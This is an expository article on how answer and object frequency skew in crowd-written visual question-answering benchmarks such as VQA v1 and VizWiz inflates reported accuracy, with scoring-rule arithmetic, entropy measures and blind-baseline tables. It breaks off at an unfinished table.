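# Answer and object frequency skew in crowd-written visual question-answering benchmarks and its effect on reported accuracy

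## How crowd-written visual question benchmarks are made and scored

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A benchmark consists of images, questions, accepted answers and a rule for marking a model's replies. Reported accuracy is the average mark over all the questions. Some questions can be answered without the image. For example, a program that never received the picture can reply "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" and usually be right. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) used this example in trying to explain why programs given only the question had done surprisingly well on its new benchmark, later called VQA v1.

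People who write questions for visual question-answering benchmarks keep asking about the same few objects, and a few answers ("yes", "2", "white") are correct far more often than the others. Frequency skew is this concentration of a benchmark's questions on a few answers (answer skew) or a few kinds of object (object skew). The most frequent answers or objects are the head of the distribution, and the many rare ones are its tail. A model can gain accuracy on a skewed benchmark by interpreting images better or by learning which answers are common, and readers cannot tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

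### Collecting VQA v1

VQA v1 is crowd-written, meaning paid online workers looked at each image and wrote the questions. Agrawal and colleagues started from 204,721 photographs in COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of scenes with several objects in each, because they expected busy scenes to draw out varied questions. But *Visual Question Answering*, Kafle and Kanan's 2016 review of the early benchmarks, reports that COCO labels 91 categories of common object, so the workers probably had a fairly narrow range of things to ask about.

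Three different workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each wrote one question per photograph, for a total of 614,163. Agrawal and colleagues asked them to stump a "smart robot" that could already name and locate the objects, recognize the scene, and read people's expressions and poses. Each question had to require the image and be easy for any human to answer from it. In pilot runs, the researchers also tried asking for questions that would stump a toddler or an alien, but the robot prompt produced the most interesting and diverse questions. The second and third workers saw the earlier questions for the same photograph, with a note that the robot already knew the answers.

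These measures discourage repetition within one photograph but not across photographs, because a worker had no way of knowing how often other people had asked the same question about other pictures. Agrawal and colleagues also describe no step in which an actual program attempted the questions, so a worker who wrote an easily guessed question wasn't told that it was easy.

Ten other workers then answered each question while looking at the image. The instructions asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and 89.32% of the answers came out as a single word. A further three workers per question answered without the image. Their guesses went into a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, where each question has 18 options:

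- the most common of the ten answers;
- up to three plausible guesses from the workers who had not seen the image;
- the ten most popular answers in the whole dataset, from "yes" and "no" to "green";
- random answers from other questions, to fill up the list.

The popular answers keep a program from inferring the type of question from the options. If "yes" appeared only under yes/no questions, a program could identify those questions by that option alone. Agrawal and colleagues also collected 150,000 questions about clip-art scenes, but most later work uses only the photographs.

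### The scoring rule

People often disagree about what they see. "White", "tan" and "off-white" may all be fair descriptions of one wall. The scoring rule for free-form answers therefore counts how many of the ten annotators gave the same answer as the model:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of annotators who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

An answer gets full marks if it matches the answers of at least three annotators. Before comparing answers, the evaluation code lowercases them, turns number words into digits, and strips articles and most punctuation, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. The match must then be exact, so "two" matches "2" but "dog" does not match "dogs".

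Under this rule, opposite answers can both earn full credit. Kafle and Kanan give an example from the dataset, "Would you like to fly in that?", to which six annotators answered "no" and four answered "yes". The score is min(6/3, 1) = 1 for "no" and min(4/3, 1) = 1 for "yes". This is an odd question that asks for an opinion, but such splits are common. Kafle and Kanan found that on more than 13% of the yes/no questions, more than three annotators had given each answer.

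The official software is slightly stricter than the formula. It leaves out each annotator in turn, scores the answer against the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. This is meant to make scores comparable with human accuracy, since a person's answer can only be checked against the other nine. If exactly three annotators gave the answer, the three rounds that leave one of them out score 2/3 and the other seven score 1, so the average is 0.9. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) lists the resulting scores, shown here beside those from the plain formula.

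| Annotators who gave the model's answer | Plain formula | Official software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% |

An answer's score does not depend on the size of the majority. If eight annotators say "yes" and two say "no", a model that answers "no" still scores 60%. Kafle and Kanan point out that this inflates scores from guessing, since always answering "yes" scores 71% on the yes/no questions even though "yes" is the majority answer to about 58% of them.

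The same rule gives low scores when people word their answers differently. For one photograph, the ten replies to "Where is the dog?" came in nine different wordings. Only "on floor" appeared twice, so it scores 60%, and each of the others ("by his food", "feeding station" and so on) scores 30%. On over 59% of "Why" questions, fewer than three annotators agreed on any answer, so no answer can get full marks. Agrawal and colleagues scored human answers with the same metric and got 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.39% on number questions and 72.67% on the rest. The most common answers therefore have two advantages, since they cover more questions and more credit is available on each of those questions.

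### Choosing from a fixed list

Most early systems treated the task as classification instead of composing an answer. A neural network took in the image and the question, scored every entry in a fixed list of answers, and returned the highest-scoring one. Teney, Anderson and colleagues, who won the 2017 VQA challenge, explained in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) that this was practical because correct answers in these datasets fall within a few hundred to a few thousand words and short phrases. Exact matching also gave little incentive to write anything longer.

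Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data. Their system could not produce the remaining 17.33%, however well it saw the image. (That is not quite the same as losing 17.33 points, because a question with one accepted answer off the list may have another on it.)

Lengthening the answer list raised accuracy only slightly. The system scored 56.93% with 500 answers, 57.75% with 1,000 and 58.15% with 2,000. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) compared lists of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 answers and found 2,000 best for every question encoding it tested. Each extra answer makes a few more questions answerable but has few training examples.

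For VQA v2, the 2017 successor to VQA v1, Teney and colleagues kept the 3,129 answers that appeared more than eight times in training. About 7% of the training questions then had no correct answer on the list. *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation* (2021) measured what a list of that length costs, by splitting 26,280 test questions according to whether the best answer was on it. For 1,558 of them it was not. The three classifiers in the comparison scored between 69.4% and 74.4% where the best answer was on the list and between 7.0% and 10.0% where it was not. (They could score above zero there presumably because a less popular accepted answer was sometimes on the list.)

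The same experiment included two models that write their answers as free text. They scored about 13% on the off-list questions, about six points above classifiers built on the same networks. That score is still very low, so the list was only part of the problem. Models trained on few examples of an answer seldom give it even when they are free to, and annotators probably agree less on these questions. There was also little incentive to fix this, because off-list questions made up only 5.9% of the test, so a six-point gain on them raises overall accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

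On smaller datasets, the answer list omits far more of the test answers. *Select, Substitute, Search* (2021) used a subset of a benchmark about outside knowledge and put all 1,084 training answers on the list, but only 42.1% of the test answers were among them.

### Overall frequency and frequency given the question

How common an answer is can be described in two ways, and it is easy to correct skew in one and miss it in the other. The overall answer distribution, P(A), is the share of all questions for which each answer is correct. The answer prior, P(A|Q), is the distribution of correct answers given the question alone. Many papers call it the language prior.

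Researchers often estimate the prior for a whole question type. Agrawal and colleagues defined types by a question's opening words, such as "How many" or "What color". *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) defined them by task, such as counting or saying whether an object is present. In VQA v1, the prior for a type is much the same in the training and validation data. For example, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) observed in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that "tennis" is the most frequent answer to "What sport" in both. A model that memorizes the prior in training can therefore use it at test time.

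An even P(A) can hide a strong P(A|Q). Take an invented test of 200 yes/no questions, in two types:

| Question type | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a ..." | 90 | 10 |
| "Is the person ..." | 10 | 90 |
| Whole test | 100 | 100 |

Over the whole test, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so a program that always answers "yes" scores 50%. A program that reads only the opening words of each question can score 90% without the image by answering "yes" to the first type and "no" to the second.

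Both figures are majority baselines, the score from always giving the most common answer, over the whole test or within each question type. If each question has one correct answer, and P(t) is the share of questions of type t, then

$$\max_a P(a) \ \le\ \sum_t P(t)\,\max_a P(a \mid t)$$

The left side is the baseline over the whole test, and the right side is the baseline within types. The right side is never smaller, because a guesser who knows the types can ignore them and give the same answer every time. Splitting the types more finely can raise the right side but never lower it, up to the limit where the guesser uses the full wording of the question.

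The full wording of a question can make its answer much easier to guess. Kafle and Kanan found 73 copies of "What color are the trees?" in VQA v1, and the majority answer was "green" for 70 of them, a far higher share than among color questions in general or in the dataset as a whole. Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, examined the depth questions of CV-Bench, which ask which of two objects is closer. They found that "books" was the right answer 60 of the 64 times it was an option, while "bookcase" was an option 42 times and never right. Shuffling the options until each letter was correct equally often would not fix this, because "books" would still usually be right when it was an option.

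A strong prior can reflect the world accurately. Most trees are green outside the benchmark too, and a person with a poor view of one would sensibly guess green. The prior is a problem for measurement because a correct "green" is almost no evidence that the model used the image.

### How current benchmarks differ

Many newer benchmarks do not rely on crowd workers for their questions. The questions in CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, come from templates. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) wrote the 2,000 questions in *WorldBench* by hand and revised each one until at least one leading model got it wrong. Many questions, including all those in WorldBench, are multiple choice with four options, and the prompt usually asks for a single letter. The models tested are now general models that write free text instead of choosing from a fixed answer list. Most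 current benchmarks come without a training set, as Brown and colleagues note, so these models have no official training split from which to learn a benchmark's answer frequencies. They can still benefit from a prior that holds in the wider world, or from training on questions produced by the same templates.

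## Which objects and answers annotators favour

The workers who wrote questions for VQA v1 could ask about anything in a photograph, but they often asked about the same objects, and the same answers recurred. Some of this skew comes from COCO, which has far more photographs of some scenes than of others. The workers also noticed only some of the objects in each photograph, and what they noticed influenced how they worded their questions, which in turn affected the answers. It is hard to tell from the finished dataset which of these effects made an answer common. If "tennis" is a frequent answer, COCO may have many tennis photographs, the workers may have liked asking about sport, or both may be true.

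Research on what people pick out of a picture helps separate these effects, though most of it concerns captions or object lists, not questions.

### What people mention

In *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* (2008), Spain and Perona used 97 photographs from Stephen Shore's visual diary of his travels in North America in the 1970s and 1980s, because they wanted pictures that nobody had taken with their experiment in mind. For each picture, 25 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each named ten objects. Together they named dozens of different objects in a typical photograph, but most of those objects appeared on fewer than five of the 25 lists. Two people's lists for the same picture usually shared only about two thirds of their objects.

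Spain and Perona defined an object's importance as the probability that a viewer mentions it first. Counting first mentions directly would take hundreds of viewers, since some objects come first less than 1% of the time. They therefore used the whole of each list, and modelled a viewer as someone drawing balls of different sizes from an urn without putting them back. If object *i* has importance π<sub>i</sub>, the chance that the viewer names it next is

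$$P(i \text{ comes next}) = \frac{\pi_i}{1 - \sum_{j\ \text{already named}} \pi_j}$$

For example, suppose a dog has importance 0.5 and a sofa 0.2. If a viewer has named only the dog so far, the chance that they name the sofa next is 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

The model fitted many photographs well, but it failed on many that had one strong central object. Viewers who named that object named it early, but 10–30% left it out. Spain and Perona suspected that some people skipped the object because it was so obvious. They changed the model so that a viewer could draw a first object and discard it without naming it. People writing questions might also skip the obvious object, particularly if they think they are addressing a robot that can already name everything in the scene.

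Spain and Perona (2011), in *Measuring and Predicting Object Importance*, tested predictions of importance on 2,841 objects. They found that an object's size and position in the frame were particularly informative, but that a popular measure of saliency, meaning how much a region stands out visually from its surroundings, was not. Berg, Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, used people's descriptions as evidence of what mattered, and also considered what the object is, what kind of scene it is in, and how likely it is to appear there. Wang, Madhyastha and Specia (2018), in *Object Counts! Bringing Explicit Detections Back into Image Captioning*, cite that work as finding that size and closeness to the centre affect whether people mention an object, and that captions often mention people and animals.

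People look at much more than they mention. For *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019), He, Tavakoli and colleagues recorded the eye movements of five people as each described 1,000 photographs aloud, using one sentence per photograph. They looked at 96% of the objects they described but described only 44% of the objects they looked at. On average, they looked at an object for 1.68 seconds if they mentioned it and 0.52 seconds if they didn't. About half of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) were on the first object in the sentence, and about a fifth were on the second.

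Written captions leave out even more. Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues (2017), in *Paying Attention to Descriptions Generated by Image Captioning Models*, studied the same 1,000 photographs, using 50 captions for each and precise outlines for 222 kinds of object and background. A caption had about a 21% chance of mentioning something present in the photograph, and a 30% chance if a separate group of viewers had looked at it. The more attention something attracted, the earlier in the sentence captions tended to name it. Exceptions included bird cages, which people looked at a lot but rarely mentioned.

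Annotators are much more likely to mention an object when someone in the picture is interacting with it. Chen and Grauman (2016), in *Subjects and Their Objects*, asked workers to draw a box around whatever a person in a photograph was interacting with. The instructions defined interacting as touching something for a purpose or watching it attentively. They collected boxes for 10,147 COCO photographs, and 80% of the boxed objects appeared in the photographs' captions. Some of them were small, such as a frisbee that a boy was reaching for.

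This 80% is not directly comparable with the 21% above. COCO has five captions per photograph, so each object probably had several chances to be mentioned, and Chen and Grauman kept only photographs in which at least four of five workers saw an interaction. Still, a gap that large suggests that people pay special attention to things in use. The answers in VQA v1 fit this pattern, with "frisbee", "skateboard", "surfboard", "kite" and "umbrella" all among its 60 most frequent.

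Reporting bias is the gap between what is in a scene and what people say about it. People leave out things that seem unimportant or too obvious to mention, so how often they mention something is a poor guide to how often it occurs.

For each of COCO's 80 object categories, Wang and colleagues counted the photographs that contain it and estimated the share of those photographs whose captions mention it. They also trained a caption generator that received only the number of objects of each category in the photograph, then removed one category at a time and measured how much worse the captions became. Removing bears made the captions much worse, although few photographs contain bears. Removing chairs or dining tables, which are common, had less effect. Across all 80 categories, the decline in caption quality correlated weakly with how often captions mention the category (Spearman's ρ = 0.23,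 p = 0.04). It correlated even more weakly with the number of photographs containing the category, and that correlation could easily be chance (ρ = 0.14, p = 0.23). Because the two correlations are close, this is only modest evidence that being common in the photographs is not enough to make an object matter to the people describing them.

### How questions differ from captions

The patterns in captions may apply only partly to VQA v1, because its workers had to write questions that a robot with good object recognition would get wrong, while caption writers describe what is in the picture. An object's size, position and use should still matter, since people presumably have to notice an object before they can ask about it.

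Agrawal and colleagues compared the nouns, verbs and adjectives in COCO's captions with those in the VQA v1 questions and answers. The differences were statistically significant for all three parts of speech (p < 0.001), but with this much text even quite small differences can be significant. The questions and answers had more adjectives about what is usual or sensible, such as "edible" and "unsafe", and more nouns such as "ethnicity" and "hairstyle". Captions had more words for groups and for several objects of one kind, such as "trio" and "cellphones". "Man" and "people" were common in both.

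People in the photographs seem to be among the most common subjects of questions as well as captions, but the questions ask about different things. This comparison used word clouds, which do not show the share of questions that name each object. Repeated questions are more direct evidence of object skew. For example, Kafle and Kanan found 73 copies of "What color are the trees?"

Counting answers is a rough substitute for counting the objects that questions ask about. In "What is the man holding?", for example, the question is about the man, but the answer might be "frisbee". A list of answers undercounts things that people mostly ask about, such as trees, and favours things they ask others to identify.

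### Which photographs COCO contains

COCO's published outlines cover 80 of the 91 object categories on its makers' full list. Wang and colleagues described each photograph only by how many objects it contains from each category, such as one person and one clock. For 2,301 of 5,000 test photographs, at least five training photographs had exactly the same counts. This overlap is partly due to the coarse description, since two photographs of one person can look nothing alike. But the categories were also almost equally frequent in the training and test photographs, so what a model learns about which objects are common in training also holds for the test.

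The choice of photographs shows clearly in the list that Agrawal and colleagues published of the 250 most frequent answers, with the number of times annotators gave each one:

| Answer | Times given | Answer | Times given |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | 10,941 | giraffe | 4,027 |
| baseball | 10,299 | surfboard | 3,934 |
| frisbee | 7,671 | wii | 3,898 |
| skiing | 5,189 | broccoli | 3,604 |
| skateboarding | 5,122 | soccer | 2,504 |
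| surfing | 4,544 | car | 1,331 |

Annotators answered "frisbee" three times as often as "soccer", and "basketball" is not on the list. "Wii", the Nintendo games console, came up five times as often as "computer". These frequencies do not match most people's everyday lives. They probably reflect a collection with many photographs of people surfing, skiing or snowboarding, and playing video games.

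The photographs may not fully explain which answers are common. "Giraffe" was three times as common an answer as "car", but COCO may not have three times as many giraffes as cars. Annotators may find giraffes more worth asking about, or they may mention cars mostly in the question.

The clip-art half of the project helps to separate the photographs from the habits of the workers. Agrawal and colleagues collected questions about 50,000 clip-art scenes through the same interface. Workers had put these scenes together from a stock of human figures, animals and objects, with no COCO photographs involved. The questions began in much the same ways as those about photographs, and the broad pattern of answers was similar too:

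| | Photographs | Clip-art scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, as a share of all questions | 38.37% | 40.66% |
| "Yes", as a share of yes/no answers | 58.83% | 55.86% |
| Number questions, as a share of all questions | 12.31% | 14.48% |
| "2", as a share of number answers | 26.04% | 39.85% |

The taste for yes/no questions, the mild lean towards "yes" and the popularity of "2" therefore do not depend on COCO's photographs. The large number of surfers and Wii players presumably does. (The clip-art is not a perfect control, because workers chose what to put in the scenes. The higher share of "2" could mean that they liked to include things in pairs.)

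### Visual priming

Annotators wrote their questions while looking at the picture, so they tended to ask about things they could see. This skews the answers even when the photographs are varied. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" People rarely think to ask this unless they are looking at a clock tower, so the answer is almost always "yes". Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming and credit earlier researchers with noticing it.

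In VQA v1, the skew is extreme for some question openings. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, and always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scores 87%. The 87% is an accuracy under VQA's lenient scoring rule, so the share of individual annotators who answered "yes" may be lower.

Priming mainly affects questions about whether something is present. A question such as "Is the man standing" presupposes the man and concerns only his posture, and the answer is "no" 69% of the time. This helps explain why "yes" leads only modestly overall. Questions beginning "Is there" make up 3.60% of VQA v1, while those beginning "Is the", "Is this" or "Are" make up 26%.

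Counting questions show signs of the same effect. "0" was the answer 8,812 times, less often than "6" (10,103 times) and about a ninth as often as "2". Photographs probably contain none of a given object more often than six of it, so the likely explanation is that people rarely ask for a count of something they cannot see.

Annotators tend to ask about objects they can see in the image, so the answer to "Is there a clock?" in VQA v1 is usually "yes". A model that learns this pattern has learned how annotators choose questions, rather than a fact about the world, such as trees being green. Answering "yes" by habit would help on VQA v1 but hurt on photographs picked at random, because most photographs do not contain a clock. Template-generated questions can avoid this priming, because a program can cover absent objects as easily as present ones, though templates introduce other skews.

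### How common the commonest answers are

The size of the skew depends heavily on the denominator. The table below combines figures from Agrawal and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues, all for VQA v1:

| Answer | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 22.82% | all answers |
| "yes" | 58.83% | answers to yes/no questions |
| "yes" | 98% | questions beginning "Is there a clock" |
| "2" | 3.22% | all answers |
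| "2" | 26.04% | number answers |
| "2" | 39% | questions beginning "How many" |
| "tennis" | 0.44% | all answers |
| "tennis" | 41% | questions beginning "What sport is" |

"Tennis" makes up a negligible share of all answers but is correct for two in five questions that ask which sport is shown. Overall answer frequencies therefore show that "yes" and "no" are very common but do not reveal most of the skew in the rest of the dataset.

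The two larger figures for "2" probably differ because one counts individual answers and the other counts questions. Most number answers come from "How many" questions, so the figures would otherwise be similar. "How many" questions make up 10.28% of VQA v1, and "2" makes up 3.22% of all answers. Even if every "2" came from a "How many" question, it would account for only about 3.22/10.28 = 31% of the individual answers to those questions. The 39% must therefore count the questions for which "2" is the accepted answer. Counting only accepted answers can increase a common answer's share. For example, if five annotators say "2" and the other five are split between "1", "3" and "4", then "2" is the accepted answer even though half of the annotators disagreed.

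Color questions are less lopsided. "White" is the most frequent color, with 41,753 answers. Questions beginning "What color" make up 8.98% of the dataset, so by the same arithmetic "white" can account for at most 19% of the answers to them. "Red", "blue", "green" and "black" follow fairly closely, with between 21,852 and 33,834 answers each. Someone guessing from the topic alone would do much worse on color questions than on sport questions. Guessing is easier when the question also names an object with a usual color, such as trees.

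Frequencies drop quickly after the first few answers. The 250th most common answer, "50", occurs 716 times, and "yes" occurs almost 800 times as often. But the tail is very long, with 23,234 different one-word answers as well as the longer ones.

### Measuring the skew

Top-k coverage is the share of answers that the k most frequent ones account for. The first four rows below are sums of the published percentages for VQA v1. The last row is the coverage that Agrawal and colleagues reported for their fixed answer list. They calculated that coverage from about one and a half times as many answers.

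| Most frequent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.82% |
| 2 | 38.17% |
| 10 | 51.11% |
| 20 | 56.17% |
| 1,000 | 82.67% |

Ten answers account for half of the total, and the next ten add only five percentage points. When each question has one correct answer, coverage at k = 1 equals the majority baseline, so it is easy to interpret, but it does not reflect how the other answers are distributed.

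Entropy takes every answer into account. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the answer before looking at the image:

$$H = -\sum_a P(a)\,\log_2 P(a)$$

The unit is the bit. If only one answer is possible, the entropy is 0. If n answers are equally likely, it is log₂ n, the highest value it can take for n answers. Two equally likely answers therefore give 1 bit. For "Is there a clock", where 98% of the answers are "yes" and the other 2% are presumably "no", the calculation is

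$$H = -0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

Treating the other yes/no figures in the same way shows how much the choice of questions matters:

| Questions | Commonest answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All yes/no questions | "yes", 58.83% | 0.98 bits |
| Beginning "Is the man standing" | "no", 69% | 0.89 bits |
| Beginning "Is there a clock" | "yes", 98% | 0.14 bits |

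The yes/no questions as a whole look almost perfectly balanced, with an entropy of 0.98 bits out of a possible 1, but the answers to the clock questions are nearly certain. This is again the difference between P(A) and P(A|Q). Averaging the entropy within each question type, weighted by that type's share of the questions, captures the difference. The invented test in the previous section, where "yes" was right for 90% of one type and 10% of the other, has an entropy of 1 bit overall but only 0.47 bits within types.

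Goyal and colleagues argue that a benchmark needs high entropy in P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question, and that an even distribution of answers overall, P(A), is not enough. They reported that the weighted average entropy of P(A|Q) rose 56% when they rebuilt VQA v1 as VQA v2.

A rise in entropy does not always make guessing harder, though. If "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of sport questions and two other sports split the rest equally, the entropy is 1.57 bits. If twenty other sports split the rest equally instead, the entropy rises to 3.53 bits, but a program that always answers "tennis" still scores 41%. Top-1 coverage is therefore better than entropy for estimating a guesser's score, although entropy better describes the whole distribution.

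### When the person asking has not seen the picture

Visual priming depends on the questioner seeing the image, so questions from people who cannot see it make a useful comparison. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built the VizWiz dataset from a phone app that let blind people take a photograph and ask a question about it aloud. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. The published dataset contains 31,173 of them, each with answers from ten sighted crowd workers. The researchers removed many others to protect privacy, including questions about financial statements and prescriptions, so the dataset does not cover everything the users wanted to know.

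In VizWiz, 4.80% of questions are yes/no questions and 1.69% are number questions, compared with 38.37% and 12.31% in VQA v1. Most VizWiz questions begin with "What", and the most common is "What is this?" VizWiz users generally ask yes/no questions, such as "Is it sunny outside?", because they do not know the answer.

The comparison between VizWiz and VQA v1 is not a clean test of visual priming. VizWiz users had practical needs, while VQA v1 crowd workers were trying to stump a robot, and many VizWiz photographs show only a few objects. But the comparison shows that the heavy use of yes/no questions in VQA v1 does not simply reflect how people ask about pictures.

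VizWiz answers are strongly skewed towards "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable", the two most common answers. Many of the photographs are blurred, dark or pointed at the wrong thing because the users could not check them. The researchers told the workers to answer "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor and "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten workers gave one of these two answers.

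The answer distribution also has a long tail, with about 58,789 different answers, or roughly one for every five the workers gave. Many are longer than those in VQA v1, partly because users often wanted text read to them. Single words make up 67.32% of the answers, compared with 89.32% in VQA v1.

Only 824 of the 3,000 most frequent answers in VizWiz are also among the 3,000 most frequent in VQA v2. Gurari and colleagues took three models trained on VQA v2, which could give only its 3,000 most frequent answers, and tested them on VizWiz. The models scored between 13% and 15%. The researchers attributed the low scores largely to the mismatch between the two sets of answers, though the poor quality of the photographs probably contributed.

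Training on VizWiz itself raised the scores to about 47%, but much of that came from VizWiz's own most common answer, "unanswerable". The best of the three models trained only on VizWiz scored 80.5% on the unanswerable questions and 27.3% on the large "other" group, which includes everything except yes/no, number and unanswerable questions. In the breakdown Gurari and colleagues used for these scores, unanswerable questions made up 34.6% of the dataset, so they contributed about 28 of the model's 47 points (0.346 × 80.5).

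## What can be scored without looking at the image

Anyone who knows a benchmark's answer frequencies can score points on it without seeing the images. A model's blind score is its score when it gets the question and any answer options, but not the image. How high that score can go depends on the answer frequencies and on how the model uses them.

### Turning frequencies into accuracy

Let w(t) be the share of questions that belong to type t, and p(a|t) the share of those questions for which a is the correct answer. If each question has exactly one correct answer, the two majority baselines and one other way of guessing have these expected scores:

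| Way of guessing | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer in the whole test | $\max_a \sum_t w(t)\,p(a \mid t)$ |
| Give the most common answer for the question's type | $\sum_t w(t)\,\max_a p(a \mid t)$ |
| Pick answers at random, in proportion to their frequency within the type | $\sum_t w(t)\sum_a p(a \mid t)^2$ |

The last row has a square because the guesser picks answer a with probability p(a|t), and a is correct with the same probability.

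Suppose 40% of a test consists of yes/no questions, and "yes" is correct for 60% of them. Another 12% are counting questions, for which "2" is correct 30% of the time. The other 48% are on mixed subjects, and their most common answer is correct only 5% of the time. Always answering "yes" scores 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%. Giving the best answer for each type scores

$$0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.12 \times 0.30 + 0.48 \times 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.036 + 0.024 = 30\%$$

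Knowing the type of every question adds only six points, and the yes/no questions still supply four fifths of the total.

Guessing answers in proportion to their frequency gets 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on the yes/no questions, which adds 20.8 points to overall accuracy. The other two types add between 1.2 and 5.8 points, depending on how the less common answers are distributed, for a total of 22% to 27%. This strategy cannot beat the per-type baseline, because the sum of the squared shares is at most the largest share. A classifier returns its highest-scoring answer, so without the image it behaves more like the majority baseline.

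A guesser who reads the whole question can do much better than 30%. Suppose a quarter of the mixed questions ask for the color of things such as trees and bananas, and the usual color is right 90% of the time. If these questions are split equally among five usual colors, each color is correct for only 4.5% of the mixed questions, so the per-type baseline can stay at 30%. A guesser who uses the noun gets 0.12 × 0.90 = 10.8 points from these questions, which raises the total to about 40%.

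Real questions seem to work this way too. In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a question-only network on either the opening words of VQA v2 questions or the remaining words, then tested it on whole questions. It scored 33.33% when trained on the openings, 35.68% when trained on the rest, and 45.09% when trained on whole questions. The words after the opening, which usually name the object, were at least as useful for guessing as the question type.

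### Blind baselines on VQA v1

Agrawal and colleagues tried several ways of guessing on VQA v1. Their networks are long out of date, but the scores show how much a learner could get from the frequencies alone:

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66% | 70.81% | 0.39% | 1.15% |
| Most common answer for the question type | 37.54% | 71.03% | 35.77% | 9.38% |
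| Nearest neighbour | 42.70% | 71.89% | 24.36% | 21.94% |
| Question-only network | 50.39% | 78.41% | 34.68% | 30.03% |
| The same network with the image | 57.75% | 80.50% | 36.77% | 43.08% |

The nearest-neighbour method does use the image. It found the four training questions closest in wording to the test question, chose the one whose image was most similar to the test image, and gave the most common answer to that question. It still scored almost eight points less than the network given only the question. A network given only the image scored 28.13%, which is worse than always answering "yes".

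Adding the image raised the question-only network's score by 7.36 points. Nearly all of this came from the "other" questions, where the gain was 13.05 points, compared with 2.09 on both yes/no and number questions. Even with the image, the network scored only one point higher on number questions than a program that gives the most common answer for each question type, so it had barely learned to count.

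### Why "yes" scores 71% on yes/no questions

"Yes" is the majority answer to only about 58% of the yes/no questions, but the lenient scoring rule can account for the rest of the 70.81% score. If "yes" gets full marks on those questions, the remaining 12.8 points must come from the other 42%. That works out to an average mark of about 30% on them, which is what the official software gives "yes" when just one of the ten annotators said it.

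The credit is probably not that evenly distributed. If "no" was the majority answer to half of the 13% of yes/no questions on which both answers earn full marks, those questions would supply about 6.5 of the 12.8 points. Questions on which one to three people said "yes" would supply the rest. (These are rough figures, because Kafle and Kanan counted majorities in the training and validation data, while the 70.81% comes from a test portion.)

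On this estimate, the skew towards "yes" adds only eight points over a coin toss, while the scoring rule adds 13, so balancing the answers would leave much of the problem in place. If "yes" were the majority answer to half the questions and still scored 30% on the other half, always answering "yes" would score 65%.

### What people score without the image

Agrawal and colleagues also scored the workers who had guessed answers for the multiple-choice version without seeing the image. These workers got 40.81%, almost ten points below the blind network, while people who could see the image got 83.30%.

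People know far more about the world than this network did, but they had not studied 370,000 training questions to learn which answers VQA v1 favours. The scores for particular question openings suggest that this mattered. The network figures here come from a simpler version that ignores most of the word order:

| Question begins | Network, blind | Network, with image | People, blind | People, with image |
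|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there" | 86.50% | 86.37% | 72.48% | 96.43% |
| "How many" | 43.78% | 40.33% | 30.45% | 86.32% |
| "What color" | 33.37% | 43.53% | 28.71% | 86.06% |
| "What animal" | 23.12% | 59.70% | 17.67% | 92.51% |
| "What sport" | 37.96% | 81.12% | 17.86% | 95.59% |

Without seeing the images, the network scored more than twice as high as people on sport questions. It had presumably learned that "tennis" is a good guess, while people had no reason to expect so much tennis. Visual priming probably explains much of the gap on "Is there" questions, because people who don't know how workers chose their questions have less reason to answer "yes" every time.

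Lack of knowledge may not fully explain the people's lower scores. Different people make different guesses, so as a group they behave a little like the proportional guesser, which scores 52% where the majority baseline scores 60%. They could also lose marks by wording a good guess in an unusual way.

### The simple baselines of 2015 and 2016

If a model can score 50% from the question alone, a complex model that scores 55% or 60% may gain little from its complexity. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering* with a model that ignored word order. It added up evidence from the words in the question and from a standard image-recognition network, then chose the answer with the highest total. It scored 55.72% on VQA v1, about the same as most of the much more complicated systems of the time, the best of which scored 57.22%.

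Because the model simply adds, it is possible to split each answer's score exactly:

$$r = r_{\text{words}} + r_{\text{image}}$$

The image can decide the model's answer even when most of that answer's score comes from the question. For one photograph and the question "what are they doing", the model correctly answered "playing baseball" with a score of 10.67, of which 8.66 (81%) came from the words and 2.01 from the image. The highest-scoring answers from the words alone were "playing wii" (10.62) and "eating" (9.97), so the model would have answered incorrectly without the image.

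Multiple-choice tests offer another way to guess. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, used Visual7W, a dataset whose questions have four options. Their model looked at one option at a time and estimated whether it was correct. They trained versions of it with different parts of the input missing:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
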